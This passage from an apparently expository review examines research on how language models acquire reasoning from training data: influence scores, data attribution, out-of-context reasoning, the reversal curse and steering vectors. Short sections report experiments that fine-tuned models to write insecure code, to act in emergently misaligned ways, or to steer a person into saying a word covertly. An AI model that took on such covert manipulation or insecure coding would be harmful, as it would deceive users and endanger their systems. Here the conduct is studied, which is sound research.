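Each can fail while the others hold, and work published since the study by Ruis and colleagues puts pressure on all four.

### Do the scores predict the effect of removing data?

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested a related kind of score on models small enough to retrain many times. They trained networks of 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and computer-generated arithmetic. Each two-step problem gives a starting number and two operations, such as "start at 17, multiply by 2, add 6". The 200 test problems add first and multiply second, an order they kept out of the training data. Their main 152-million-parameter model solved all 200, while models trained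 without the arithmetic solved none.

The scores came from a method called MAGIC, which works backwards through every update of the actual training run to calculate how the loss on a test problem would change if a given block of 512 tokens had counted slightly less. To check the scores, Lee and colleagues retrained the model without random sets of blocks and compared the predicted changes in loss with the real ones. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores rank the removals in exactly the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance.

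MAGIC failed over a full training run. The quantity it carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at every step, which makes it about one and a half times as large after 100 steps, but more than $10^{50}$ times as large after the full run's 30,518 steps. That is beyond the range of numbers such programs normally use, and 44.7 per cent of the scores came out infinite or undefined. When Lee and colleagues capped the growth and repeated the calculation, every score was finite, but the correlation with retraining was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 removals per run, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

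The correlation was much higher over short stretches of training. When Lee and colleagues restarted the 152-million-parameter model from a checkpoint, trained it for 100 more steps and scored only those steps, the median correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 at four stages of learning. In the smaller model, extending the training to 400 steps lowered the correlation to −0.08.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, explain why the length of training matters. Methods of this kind use a linear approximation of a change's effect at each training step. The error at each step grows with the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move, and the errors add up over the remaining steps. When they cut the learning rate to a twelfth for Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the correlation between the estimated effects and the results of retraining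 rose from 0.28 to 0.67. They got both figures after correcting the usual formulas, which assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use.

One reply is that Ruis and colleagues used a different method, with influence functions that start from the finished model and never go back through the training run, so nothing can overflow. They also ran their own removal tests. In addition to the DROP test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples from RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. Removing the 2,000 most influential examples lowered its accuracy to 74 per cent, compared with 82 per cent after random removal. These results support the scores, but all come from brief fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Lee and Deng and their colleagues also find the best agreement in that setting, so the tests don't show how well the scores work for pretraining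 on trillions of tokens.

The reply also has a weakness: a score calculated from the finished model applies to that model as it is now, but the claim about strategies concerns which documents built the ability in the first place. Lee and colleagues found that the two can differ. Before their 152-million-parameter model could solve any test problems, worked examples were 2.8 times as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks as in the data overall. Once the model could solve most of them, worked examples were only 1.4 times as common, while the ratio for ordinary web text had risen from 0.2 to 0.8. A researcher who looked only at the later stage would have underestimated the role of the worked examples.

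The scores are also weak evidence about individual documents. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks in training runs that differed only in details such as random seed, batch size or training algorithm. The rankings hardly agreed, with correlations of 0.09 at most, but the share of each type of text at the top was stable. Ruis and colleagues' results are similar. Their two models gave identical answers when asked for the capital of Belgium, but the influence scores for that answer correlated at only 0.19, the highest value for any question the models shared. Documents containing slope calculations still ranked high for both models. It is therefore safer to conclude that slope calculations of some kind matter than that a particular worksheet does.

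Ruis and colleagues also argue that the influential documents are intuitively relevant to the questions. This supports their case less than it seems to, because a ranking can put sensible documents at the top and still predict almost nothing about the effects of retraining. Lee and colleagues tried a much simpler score, the product of two gradients at a single checkpoint. It placed arithmetic among the helpful blocks and web text among the harmful ones, as expected, but its correlation with retraining was at most 0.21. A top-ranked document can also look irrelevant. For the question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), the top document for the 35B model was a listing for a lunar eclipse in 1946. Ruis and colleagues think this may be noise, but they cannot rule out that the listing affected the answer.

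### Is the similarity due to the method or the format?

Worked answers to slope questions share both a procedure and a layout. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two. They took five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, reading, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. They rewrote each benchmark's questions in seven answer formats: two that require a judgement such as "True" or "No", four that require the label of one of four options, and one that requires JSON, a notation programs use to exchange data. This produced 35 datasets, any two of which could share a task, a type of format, both or neither.

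For 64 questions from each dataset, they calculated the gradient of the loss on the answer. Two gradients that point in the same direction would change the model in the same way, and the cosine of the angle between them measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. Because individual gradients are noisy, even two questions from the same dataset have a cosine well below 1. Kim and colleagues therefore divide the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$, written $\hat c(A,B)$, by the typical cosine within them:

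$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}.$$

For example, if pairs of questions within each dataset have an average cosine of 0.25 and pairs across the two average 0.10, the corrected value is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4.

Corrected values were near 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same answer format, and close to 0 for the same benchmark in two different formats. A mathematics problem and a trivia question that both end in "B" pull the parameters in similar directions, but two versions of the same mathematics problem, one answered with "B" and the other in JSON, do not. The pattern held for eight models from four families and was already present early in pretraining.

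This matters because developers use gradients to choose training data. The LESS method, for example, picks the examples whose gradients best match those of a target benchmark. Kim and colleagues examined LESS's published selections and found that, for a multiple-choice target, it had picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. They also list several papers that treat gradients as a sign of skill or knowledge, including Kou and colleagues' 2025 influence study of mathematical and code reasoning.

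Kim and colleagues do not extend their criticism to Ruis and colleagues. They write that the influence of pretraining documents on a model's output is "a different object" from the similarity between fine-tuning examples. This is true of the scores themselves, but less so of the correlations between them. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of two answers, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the document gradients, which records how they vary across the sample. It follows from the influence formula that the correlation between the two lists of scores is

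$$r=\frac{g_a^{\top}Mg_b}{\sqrt{(g_a^{\top}Mg_a)\,(g_b^{\top}Mg_b)}},\qquad M=H^{-1}C\,H^{-1}.$$

This is again a cosine between two gradients, except that the matrix $M$ weights some directions more than others. If the two answers had identical gradients, the correlation would be 1 for almost any collection of documents, even one containing only recipes. A high correlation therefore shows that two answers depend on the parameters in similar ways. It cannot show whether the similarity comes from the method or the layout, which is what Kim and colleagues were testing.

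The best evidence on the other side comes from the control questions that Ruis and colleagues wrote. One is "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?", followed by the same kind of instruction to think step by step that ends the real questions. It shares their topic and much of their wording, but there is nothing to calculate. For the 7B model, this question had an average correlation of 0.05 with the real slope questions, while those correlated at 0.32 with one another, so a shared topic is clearly not enough to produce the higher correlation.

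Ruis and colleagues also used the unrelated questions to set a threshold. For each task, they found the highest correlation between any of its questions and any question outside the reasoning set, then counted how many pairs of questions within the task had a higher correlation.

| Task | Model | Pairs above the threshold, out of 190 | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 | 0.96 |
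| Slopes | 7B | 120 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 | 0.95 |

For slopes, most pairs are more alike than surface similarity alone ever made two questions in this study. For arithmetic, fewer than half are.

The controls' weakness is that they match the real questions but not the real answers. A real slope question gets a worked answer of several lines, with a formula and a substitution, while the control gets a few sentences and no calculation. Kim and colleagues found that the answer's format matters, and the controls don't hold it constant.

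Some of Ruis and colleagues' examples suggest that formatting matters here too. The questions about the chemical symbol for gold and the larva of a housefly correlate at 0.63, though they share only short answers with one word in quotation marks. Two control questions, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, correlate at 0.38. Ruis and colleagues accept that formatting drives part of the correlation, and they generally see the highest values where questions share both a procedure and formatting.

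The numbers also seem to affect the correlation. The scores for (5 − 3) × 12 and (4 − 2) × 15, whose answers both multiply something by 2, correlate at 0.94. The scores for (5 + 6) × 10 and (6 + 10) × 6 correlate at 0.49. The layouts of the second pair also match less closely, so the numbers may not account for the whole difference, but there is no reason to expect a difference from a procedure that works for any numbers.

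A researcher could test whether layout explains the correlation by asking for the same slope calculation as a paragraph, a table and a program, and by putting an unrelated calculation into the layout of the slope answers. If the slope answers still correlated with each other but the unrelated calculation did not correlate with them, layout could not be the explanation.

The influential documents already provide part of such a test. A JavaScript function and a multiple-choice question ranked high for slope answers written as prose and equations, which a match in format can't easily explain. The general prominence of code is less helpful, because code and StackExchange were also over-represented among the top documents for the control questions, which required no reasoning.

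The experiment by Kim and colleagues is limited by its short answers. Each is a letter, a number, a single word or a short piece of JSON, with no working. A gradient calculated on the letter "B" can reflect little of how someone would solve the problem. The results show that people should check for the effect of format before reading gradient similarity as shared skill, but the experiment did not test whether the gradients of full worked solutions reflect the method.

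### Does a missing answer rule out retrieval?

Ruis and colleagues found almost no answers to reasoning questions among the top documents, but they had scored only a sample of the training data. They acknowledge that this allows the opposite conclusion, that the models rely for their reasoning on a few rare documents missing from the sample. They consider this unlikely because the top documents are relevant to the questions, while many answers to reasoning steps were in the sample but were not influential. They also note that the correlations within tasks are highly significant and that the control questions, which only look similar, do not show the same results. Finally, they doubt that a model would learn to retrieve from such rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers, one of the simplest forms of mathematical reasoning.

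The uninfluential answers are the most direct evidence about retrieval. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for documents containing answers and counted how many ranked in the top 1,000, or 0.02 per cent.

| | Documents found | In the top 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, answers to reasoning steps | 43 | 9 |
| 7B, answers to factual questions | 73 | 35 |
| 35B, answers to reasoning steps | 7 | 4 |
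| 35B, answers to factual questions | 17 | 15 |

In one case, two documents together contained everything needed to answer an arithmetic question. Ranked by influence on the answer, they came 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million, which puts the second among the documents that most reduced the answer's probability. If the model had been copying its steps from these documents, they should have ranked much higher.

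The difference is clear for the 7B model, but the 35B numbers are too small to mean much. Even 9 out of 43 is far above the one document in 5,000 that would rank that high by chance. This is less striking than it sounds, because Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents completely and the rest only in part. A document that contains 5 − 3 = 2 is also usually about arithmetic, so it might help for that reason.

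Low influence is harder to interpret for very common sums, because it could also result from memorisation. A model's training data may contain 5 − 3 = 2 many thousands of times. If the model has memorised the result, removing any one of those documents would change almost nothing, so each would get a tiny score. This repetition cannot fully explain the low scores, because the height of Mount Everest is also common on the web and its sources still ranked high, but small sums are surely more common still.

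Whole slope answers are much harder to memorise than the individual steps. With whole-number coordinates up to 100, there are a hundred million possible pairs of points but only about ten thousand possible subtractions. A model could follow a general sequence (write the formula, insert the numbers, subtract, divide) and still retrieve the result of each subtraction from memory. The same documents would then influence every slope question, because the sequence is always the same, and no document with a particular calculation would stand out. This is close to what Ruis suspected before the project began. The influence scores are good evidence that the sequence is general, but much weaker evidence that the arithmetic is.

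Two omissions make it harder to conclude more from the influence scores. The scores cover only the feed-forward layers, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that the attention layers may determine the actual numbers. The scores also leave out the fine-tuning data, although the answers came from fine-tuned models. Such data often contain worked solutions, some of which may have shown how to find a slope. Ruis and colleagues reply that, according to earlier research, fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. Even so, fine-tuning may have taught the step-by-step layout, which would matter a good deal if layout drives part of the correlation.

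### How general is the method?

Ruis and colleagues found no transfer between different kinds of problem, so their study can provide evidence of one procedure for slopes and another for arithmetic, but not of a strategy that covers both. Lee and colleagues could examine generality more directly because they wrote the arithmetic themselves.

The test problems require an addition followed by a multiplication. The training data included additions followed by subtractions, and subtractions followed by multiplications, but never additions followed by multiplications. Solving all 200 problems therefore meant joining two familiar steps in a new order, which is a real but modest case of combining partial examples.

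The training arithmetic came in four families. Here is how each would treat the problem of starting at 17, multiplying by 2 and adding 6:

- Worked examples state the problem in a fixed code-like notation, followed by the word WORK, the results 34 and 40, and the final answer.
- Verbal procedures describe the same steps in sentences.
- Code traces write them as lines of a program, with the value of x after each line.
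- Primitive facts use the same operations on unrelated numbers, such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418, and never feed one result into the next.

Lee and colleagues tested which family the model needed by returning to a checkpoint that could solve 17 of the 200 problems. They removed one family at a time from the next stage's data, trained the model for eight passes over the rest, and repeated this with three random seeds. For comparison, they removed the same number of blocks at random.

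| Removed from the training data | Problems solved out of 200, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 |
| Random blocks | 148 |

The results for code traces and verbal procedures are not statistically distinguishable from those from random removal. Part of the small shortfall may also come from the mix of training data, because removing a whole arithmetic family reduced arithmetic to 43 per cent of the data, while random removal kept it at 50 per cent.

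The worked examples are the only family in the same format as the test. A model that has gone eight passes without seeing that format may still be able to do the sums but no longer write them in the required form. The result therefore does not establish that models learn a method from demonstrations and get nothing from explanations or code.

Other results from the same study make this a serious possibility. Lee and colleagues gave their arithmetic-trained models 783 ordinary arithmetic problems in several formats. Some models got up to 99 per cent right when the problems appeared in symbols or in a stock verbal form, but none got more than 2 per cent right when the same problems appeared in plain English. Separating skill from format would require testing the model that had lost its worked examples on problems written as code or as verbal procedures. The reported accuracy for the deletion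 experiment covers only the original format.

The result for primitive facts is easier to interpret. These facts have neither the format of the test problems nor their chained steps, but the model solved 22 fewer problems after they were removed than after random removal. Separate sums evidently helped it with problems that chain sums together. This agrees with the results from the slope questions, which suggested that a model learns a sequence of steps from some documents and the results of individual steps from others.

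The models mostly failed outside the range of their training, which covered adding and subtracting numbers from 1 to 99 and multiplying by numbers from 2 to 12. No model got more than 0.5 per cent right when adding or subtracting three-digit numbers, or more than 4 per cent when multiplying by 16. The main 152-million-parameter model did somewhat better when the number being multiplied was larger. It solved 95 of 200 multiplications of four-digit numbers, although only 49 of them were within its training range, but it solved none with five-digit numbers. A person who could add 45 to any number but could not add 145 would hardly seem to understand addition. However, these models are very small, and larger ones may learn a more general method from the same kind of data.

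One comparison suggests that something learned from one kind of text can carry over to another. Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-parameter model on web text and another on code, neither of which contained their arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model trained first on web text solved 26 of the 200 test problems, and the one trained first on code solved 130. Jiang and colleagues (2026) pursue a related idea called procedural pretraining, in which a language model is first trained on abstract data.

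It is unclear what the code-trained model gained from its earlier training. It may have learned to track a value as it changes from line to line, which would be a fairly general skill, or it may just have been more used to symbols, digits and rigid layouts. Removing the code traces from the arithmetic phase did no more harm than removing random blocks, whichever text the model had started with. So the benefit came from the earlier training on code, but the experiment doesn't show which part of that code was responsible.

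## Rules inferred from scattered examples

Researchers use influence scores to trace a model's answer back to its sources in text that was not written for the experiment. They can also write the training documents themselves, make sure that no document states a certain rule, and then ask the trained model about the rule without showing it any examples in the prompt. If the model reliably answers correctly, it must have drawn on many of the documents.

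Inferring a rule from scattered examples is a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts spread over its training data that are not in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2023, fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that speaks German. The model replied in German when they prompted it as Pangolin. Those descriptions stated the rule outright, whereas Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained models only on a rule's consequences.

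### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents, each giving the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place. City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago in one document, 16,900 kilometres from Sydney in another, and north of Kinshasa in a third.

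One distance narrows the location down to a circle around the known city. A second circle crosses the first at two points, and a third usually shows which of the two is right. The researchers made the circles approximate by adding a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounding the result to the nearest hundred. They also excluded known cities within 2,000 kilometres of the location, so that the name of a nearby city could not reveal the answer.

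The researchers fine-tuned each of ten models with a single pass through the documents. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. Guessing among the five cities would give 20 per cent. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about food, which the training documents never mentioned. On multiple-choice questions about a common food in each coded city, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent, where the other four options were dishes from nearby countries.

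GPT-3.5 had probably learned in pretraining roughly how far Paris is from other cities, so treating "City 50337" as another word for Paris would lower its training loss on all the documents about that code at once. It could do this without drawing circles. The instructions with every question made this easier by explaining that a company encodes real cities with ID numbers.

The main failure fits this explanation. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Imprecision does not fully explain this error, because the models could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. They tended to answer with well-known places, which is why Treutlein and colleagues chose five famous cities for the main experiment.

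### Functions and coins

In a second task, the hidden item was an arithmetic function. Treutlein and colleagues gave random six-letter names to 19 functions, such as x + 14 or x divided by 3 and rounded down. About half of the training documents were short Python programs that called a function on one number between −99 and 98 and gave the output. The other half combined functions, or added a number to a function's output or subtracted a number from it.

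In the simple programs, the model saw each input about 13 times per function, so a stored table of 198 outputs would have been enough to predict them. Such a table contains no definition, but the fine-tuned models could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add. In another run with larger constants, they still did well on functions like x + 883, so it is unlikely that they only recognised definitions common on the web. They did much worse when a question applied one function to the output of another, beating the baseline by only 6 per cent, although the training data had included such combinations of other functions.

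The coin task gives the clearest evidence that a model can combine many documents. Each document recorded a single toss of a named coin. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70 per cent of the time in half of the training runs and 80 per cent in the other half. Telling these apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least about 122 tosses. Treutlein and colleagues asked each model to choose between the two figures and looked at the probabilities it gave them. From these they could tell which bias the training data had for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The difference showed only in the probabilities, however. Every model preferred the answer 0.8, so the half trained on 70 per cent coins would have given the wrong figure.

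The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of an unmodified GPT-3.5. This worked worse than fine-tuning on every task, and essentially failed for the cities and coins. The comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning used about 5,000 documents per city and the researchers did not let the model write out any reasoning. Still, going from 10 documents to 200 hardly helped. Because the unmodified model cannot combine the documents even when they are in the prompt, Treutlein and colleagues infer that a fine-tuned model does not work out the city by recalling and combining them when questioned. It more likely combines them during training.

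The models did best when every example carried the same label. In another task, each document used one of two functions without naming it, and the models beat the baseline at identifying the right pair but still did poorly. This weakness may limit what models can learn from pretraining, because text on the web rarely attaches a unique code name to every use of a strategy. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, but both models are now old.

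### The policy behind a set of choices

The name of a city is a fact, and x + 14 is a procedure for one kind of sum. Betley and colleagues came closer to a strategy in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), where they fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option in many invented situations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment, reports that the training data consistently favoured one kind of option without ever labelling it as risky or safe. Afterwards, the models could report the policy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "risk-seeking".

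Of the experiments on out-of-context reasoning, this comes closest to a strategy learned by association across data. "Take the risk" is a policy that applies whatever the stakes are, and it is the only thing that links the training examples. To describe it, a model has to pick up what the choices have in common. But the policy is very simple, because once the model has recognised which option is riskier, it has nothing more to work out.

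Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested three of Betley and colleagues' set-ups on openly available models. A version of Google's Gemma 2 trained on risky choices described itself in line with that training in all of its answers, and a Qwen model trained to write insecure code did so in 85 per cent. In the third set-up, a game, the model has to get a person to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it first or letting the person guess what it is doing. The figures for two different words were 66 and 56 per cent.

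The answers about the game show that the model can name its goal, but not that it knows its strategy, even though the game requires planning over several turns. The questions ask which word the model wants the person to say, and none of those that Bozoukov and colleagues list asks how it gets people to say it. The questions about risk have a different weakness. A model that had become more inclined towards anything risky would answer "risk" to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" without knowing anything about its own decisions.

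Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) extended the finding to a newer model, GPT-4.1, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained it on data known to make models behave harmfully and then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model and the repaired ones. However, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that models' descriptions of themselves generally predict their behaviour only weakly, so success after narrow fine-tuning may not carry over to strategies learned in ordinary training.

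### Programs read but never run

Much pretraining text describes methods without applying them, as a recipe or a computer program does. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can carry out a method after only reading its description in training. Ruis is a co-author, and the experiment follows up the earlier finding that code for calculating slopes in the training data influences a model's worked answers about slopes.

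Suppose a program called Blorp multiplies its input by 3 and then subtracts 4 if the result is over 20. The training text contains Blorp's code, but no document gives its output for any number. At test time, the model gets a word problem that asks for Blorp's output for 9 without showing the code. The model can find the right answer, 23, only if it learned something in training that it can use as a program.

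Cook and colleagues randomly generated programs of this kind and trained models in two stages, first on the code of 100 programs with 30 worked runs of each, then on the code of another 100 programs without any runs. After both stages, Qwen3-14B correctly answered 37 per cent of questions about the second group. With only one of the stages, accuracy was low or negligible. Training on code alone was therefore not enough, and the model first had to learn from other programs how code in its training text relates to answers.

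Here the model combines documents that each supply part of a method. It learns the general skill of running a remembered program from the worked runs, and gets the text of the particular program from other documents. The larger models got some answers right without writing any steps, so they do not depend entirely on writing out the code first. But accuracy was higher with a chain of thought, so models may get many of their answers by recalling the code, writing it out and following it like any other instruction. They were still more reliable when the code was in the prompt.

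A cipher version of the experiment tests generality more directly. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and web text contains far more examples for a shift of 13 than for most others. Cook and colleagues invented three variations on standard ciphers and trained GPT-4o either on examples with a similar imbalance or on the ciphers' code. The model trained on examples got worse when the shift changed, while the one trained on code was affected much less. Training on both gave the best results. So for a model that has already learned to use code in this way, one statement of a general method can correct the narrow biases it would pick up from unrepresentative examples. On the random programs, a single piece of code worked about as well as up to 100 examples.

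The stages could also come in a different order. Models that first read all the programs, and later saw worked runs of some, could then run others whose runs they had never seen. They learned to do this faster with reinforcement learning than with ordinary fine-tuning, which at first mainly led them to memorise the examples.

### Facts that stay apart

Models do not always combine what they read, even for inferences much simpler than finding a rule in scattered examples. A well-known case is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023. A model trained on "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" may fail to answer which country has Copperton as its capital. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a true inverse, and that swapping the words does not always give one. For instance, "A robin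 is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin.

The failure is understandable because, under next-token prediction, the sentence about Andoria trains the model to predict Copperton after Andoria but never Andoria after Copperton. This also fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that a passage loses its influence when its phrases come in the opposite order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a remedy that changes only the training data. But a model that answers in both directions need not be using the same piece of knowledge for both. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models trained with other remedies and found signs that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

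Treutlein and colleagues' models could still invert functions, giving x for a known output, even though the output always followed the input in training. The researchers suggest this works because the functions are simple and the models already learned to invert them in pretraining. If so, the reversal curse mainly affects arbitrary facts, and models can avoid it on rules with a familiar structure.

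Models also struggle to combine two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on invented couples and birthplaces. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly, and they could usually name the city where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included direct answers to such questions about 450 other couples.

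Models did better when both facts about a couple were in the same training document, and also when only the first fact was new. For example, a model learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and the question depended on a fact about Scala from pretraining. Llama 3 8B knew the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the pretraining facts about 65 per cent of the time, but without intermediate steps it answered only about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have answered about 65 per cent correctly. The food questions about coded cities have the same form, with one new fact and the rest from pretraining.

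Results for facts from pretraining are also uneven. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) found that the best models joined two known facts over 80 per cent of the time when the link between them was a country, but only around 5 per cent of the time when it was a year.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail because of the middle item, "Hay". Training on the first fact teaches a model to produce "Hay", and training on the second teaches it what to do when "Hay" is in the input. To combine the facts without writing "Hay" down, the model has to use its own internal output as an input, and the two forms may not match. This also suggests why inferring the city is easier. All the documents about City 50337 train the model to link one name to one place, whereas no document about Russ trains it to link Russ to Showing. A strategy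 whose steps come from different documents may need links like the one from Russ to Showing, unless the model writes the steps down.

The wording of the training text makes a large difference to what a model learns. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that models learn which words appear together more readily than they learn the fact itself. They invented 20 countries with capitals, each capital famous for an animal, and wrote the facts in two ways. The plain version states that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. The indirect version gives several cities a colour each and then states that the capital of Andoria is the green one. Because the passage also names other cities, the model cannot predict the sentence from which words appear together.

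One test of what a model had learned compared its probability for "Copperton" after "The capital of Andoria is" and after "The capital of Andoria is not". The models trained on plain text gave nearly the same probability in both cases, as one would expect if they had learned only a link between the words. Their scores on other tasks also suggest this.

| Llama 3 8B, per cent correct | Plain text | Indirect text |
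|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison using the fact | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-step question | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The score of 92.5 on two-step questions is hard to reconcile with the chance-level results of Balesni and colleagues, since both facts were new in both studies. Zhang and colleagues used far fewer facts and put five sample questions with answers in the prompt, so the training text may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a model evidently learns a fact in a more usable form when it has to work the fact out from the text. When Zhang and colleagues reset parameters to their values before fine-tuning, they found that the word links depended on the middle layers and the usable facts on the lowest third.

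Word links can be useful, however. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2026), Wu, Das and colleagues first made models memorise pairs of invented names, such as Gene Finley and Cody Ross, with a meaningless token between them. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". With 50 pairs and a single phrasing, a small Qwen model's accuracy on ten new phrasings per type of fact rose from 36 to 76 per cent. The model could also answer questions about pairs that appeared only in the memorising stage, and questions in languages such as German and Japanese.

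More memorising led to better results, contrary to the usual worry about rote learning. For one type of fact, authors and their works, accuracy on new phrasings was 35 per cent when the models had gone through the pairs 3 times beforehand and 98 per cent when they had gone through them 10 times. In one run, training on only one pair and one phrasing produced 75 per cent accuracy.

This resembles the reversed order of training in *Programming by Backprop*, where the model also stores text first and learns to use it from a few later examples. The result weakens the claim that a model can use what it has learned by rote only in its original wording. But the model learns only that the meaningless token stood for "mother". It does not infer who Angela Becker's mother is, because that name was already in the memorised pairs. Learning a general way to read stored facts is a much smaller achievement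 than forming a new method from them.

### A new rule or an old concept

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for the successes. They think the models already had the relevant concept from pretraining, and fine-tuning merely pushed them towards it. On this view, a model trained on risky choices already has a representation of risk that affects many kinds of output, and training strengthens that representation rather than building a rule from the examples.

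Their evidence comes from looking at what fine-tuning changes. They used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the original ones stay fixed. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of parameters $W$, the simplest adapter changes the result to

$$Wx + b\,(a^{\top}x),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two learned lists of numbers. The quantity in brackets is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of the same list $b$. If one drops the bracket and adds a fixed amount of $b$ every time, the result is a steering vector, a constant push in one direction.

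Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with adapters that could have used 64 directions. Nearly everything an adapter added lay along one line, whether the input was a training example or an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They then trained steering vectors directly, which worked as well as the adapters, or better, on the city, function and risk tasks. For a model trained to avoid risk, the tokens closest to the learned direction included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. Bozoukov and colleagues found that one vector could also reproduce most of the self-descriptions in the insecure-code and word-game tasks. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, which is evidence against models having a general ability to observe their own policies.

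The explanation fits some later results. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act in general as if it lived in that century. Bird names can't teach a model how people lived then, so the training must have activated something it had already learned.

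This explanation fits the functions less well, because a model is unlikely to have a ready-made concept for x + 883, or for 3x + 2, which Wang and colleagues used. It probably has separate representations of adding, multiplying and particular numbers, and the vector selects a combination of them. Vectors for the same function also differed considerably between training runs, and the tokens closest to them gave no indication of their meaning. A single vector also does not prove that the model already had the content. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors often improve mathematical reasoning about as much as full training does, and interprets this as the amplification of existing features. But it assumes, without testing it, that a vector cannot create new features.

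If Wang and colleagues are right about risk, the models still have a general representation of caution that covers several languages and many kinds of decision. This goes well beyond surface patterns, and it must have formed in pretraining. The fine-tuning experiments would then show that models can find such a concept from scattered examples, but would reveal little about how they acquired it or how many documents that took.

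Separating the two explanations would require a rule for which the model has no ready-made concept. Plunkett and colleagues came close, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They generated random weights for the features of a decision, as if someone choosing a flat cared a great deal about light, somewhat about rent and hardly at all about noise. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices that followed the weights, the model could report the weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. A random set of weights has no ready-made label like "risk-seeking", but the model already knew what each feature was and what it means to care about one, so training may have strengthened or weakened several existing concepts by different amounts.

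*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (October 2026) found that models that learned invented algorithms from Python code alone could use them in other programming languages, though the models had already learned how the languages correspond. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) found that models learned to make the right decisions long before they could report faithfully on them, and that the ability to report then appeared abruptly. If a single push towards a familiar concept produced both abilities, we would expect them to improve together.

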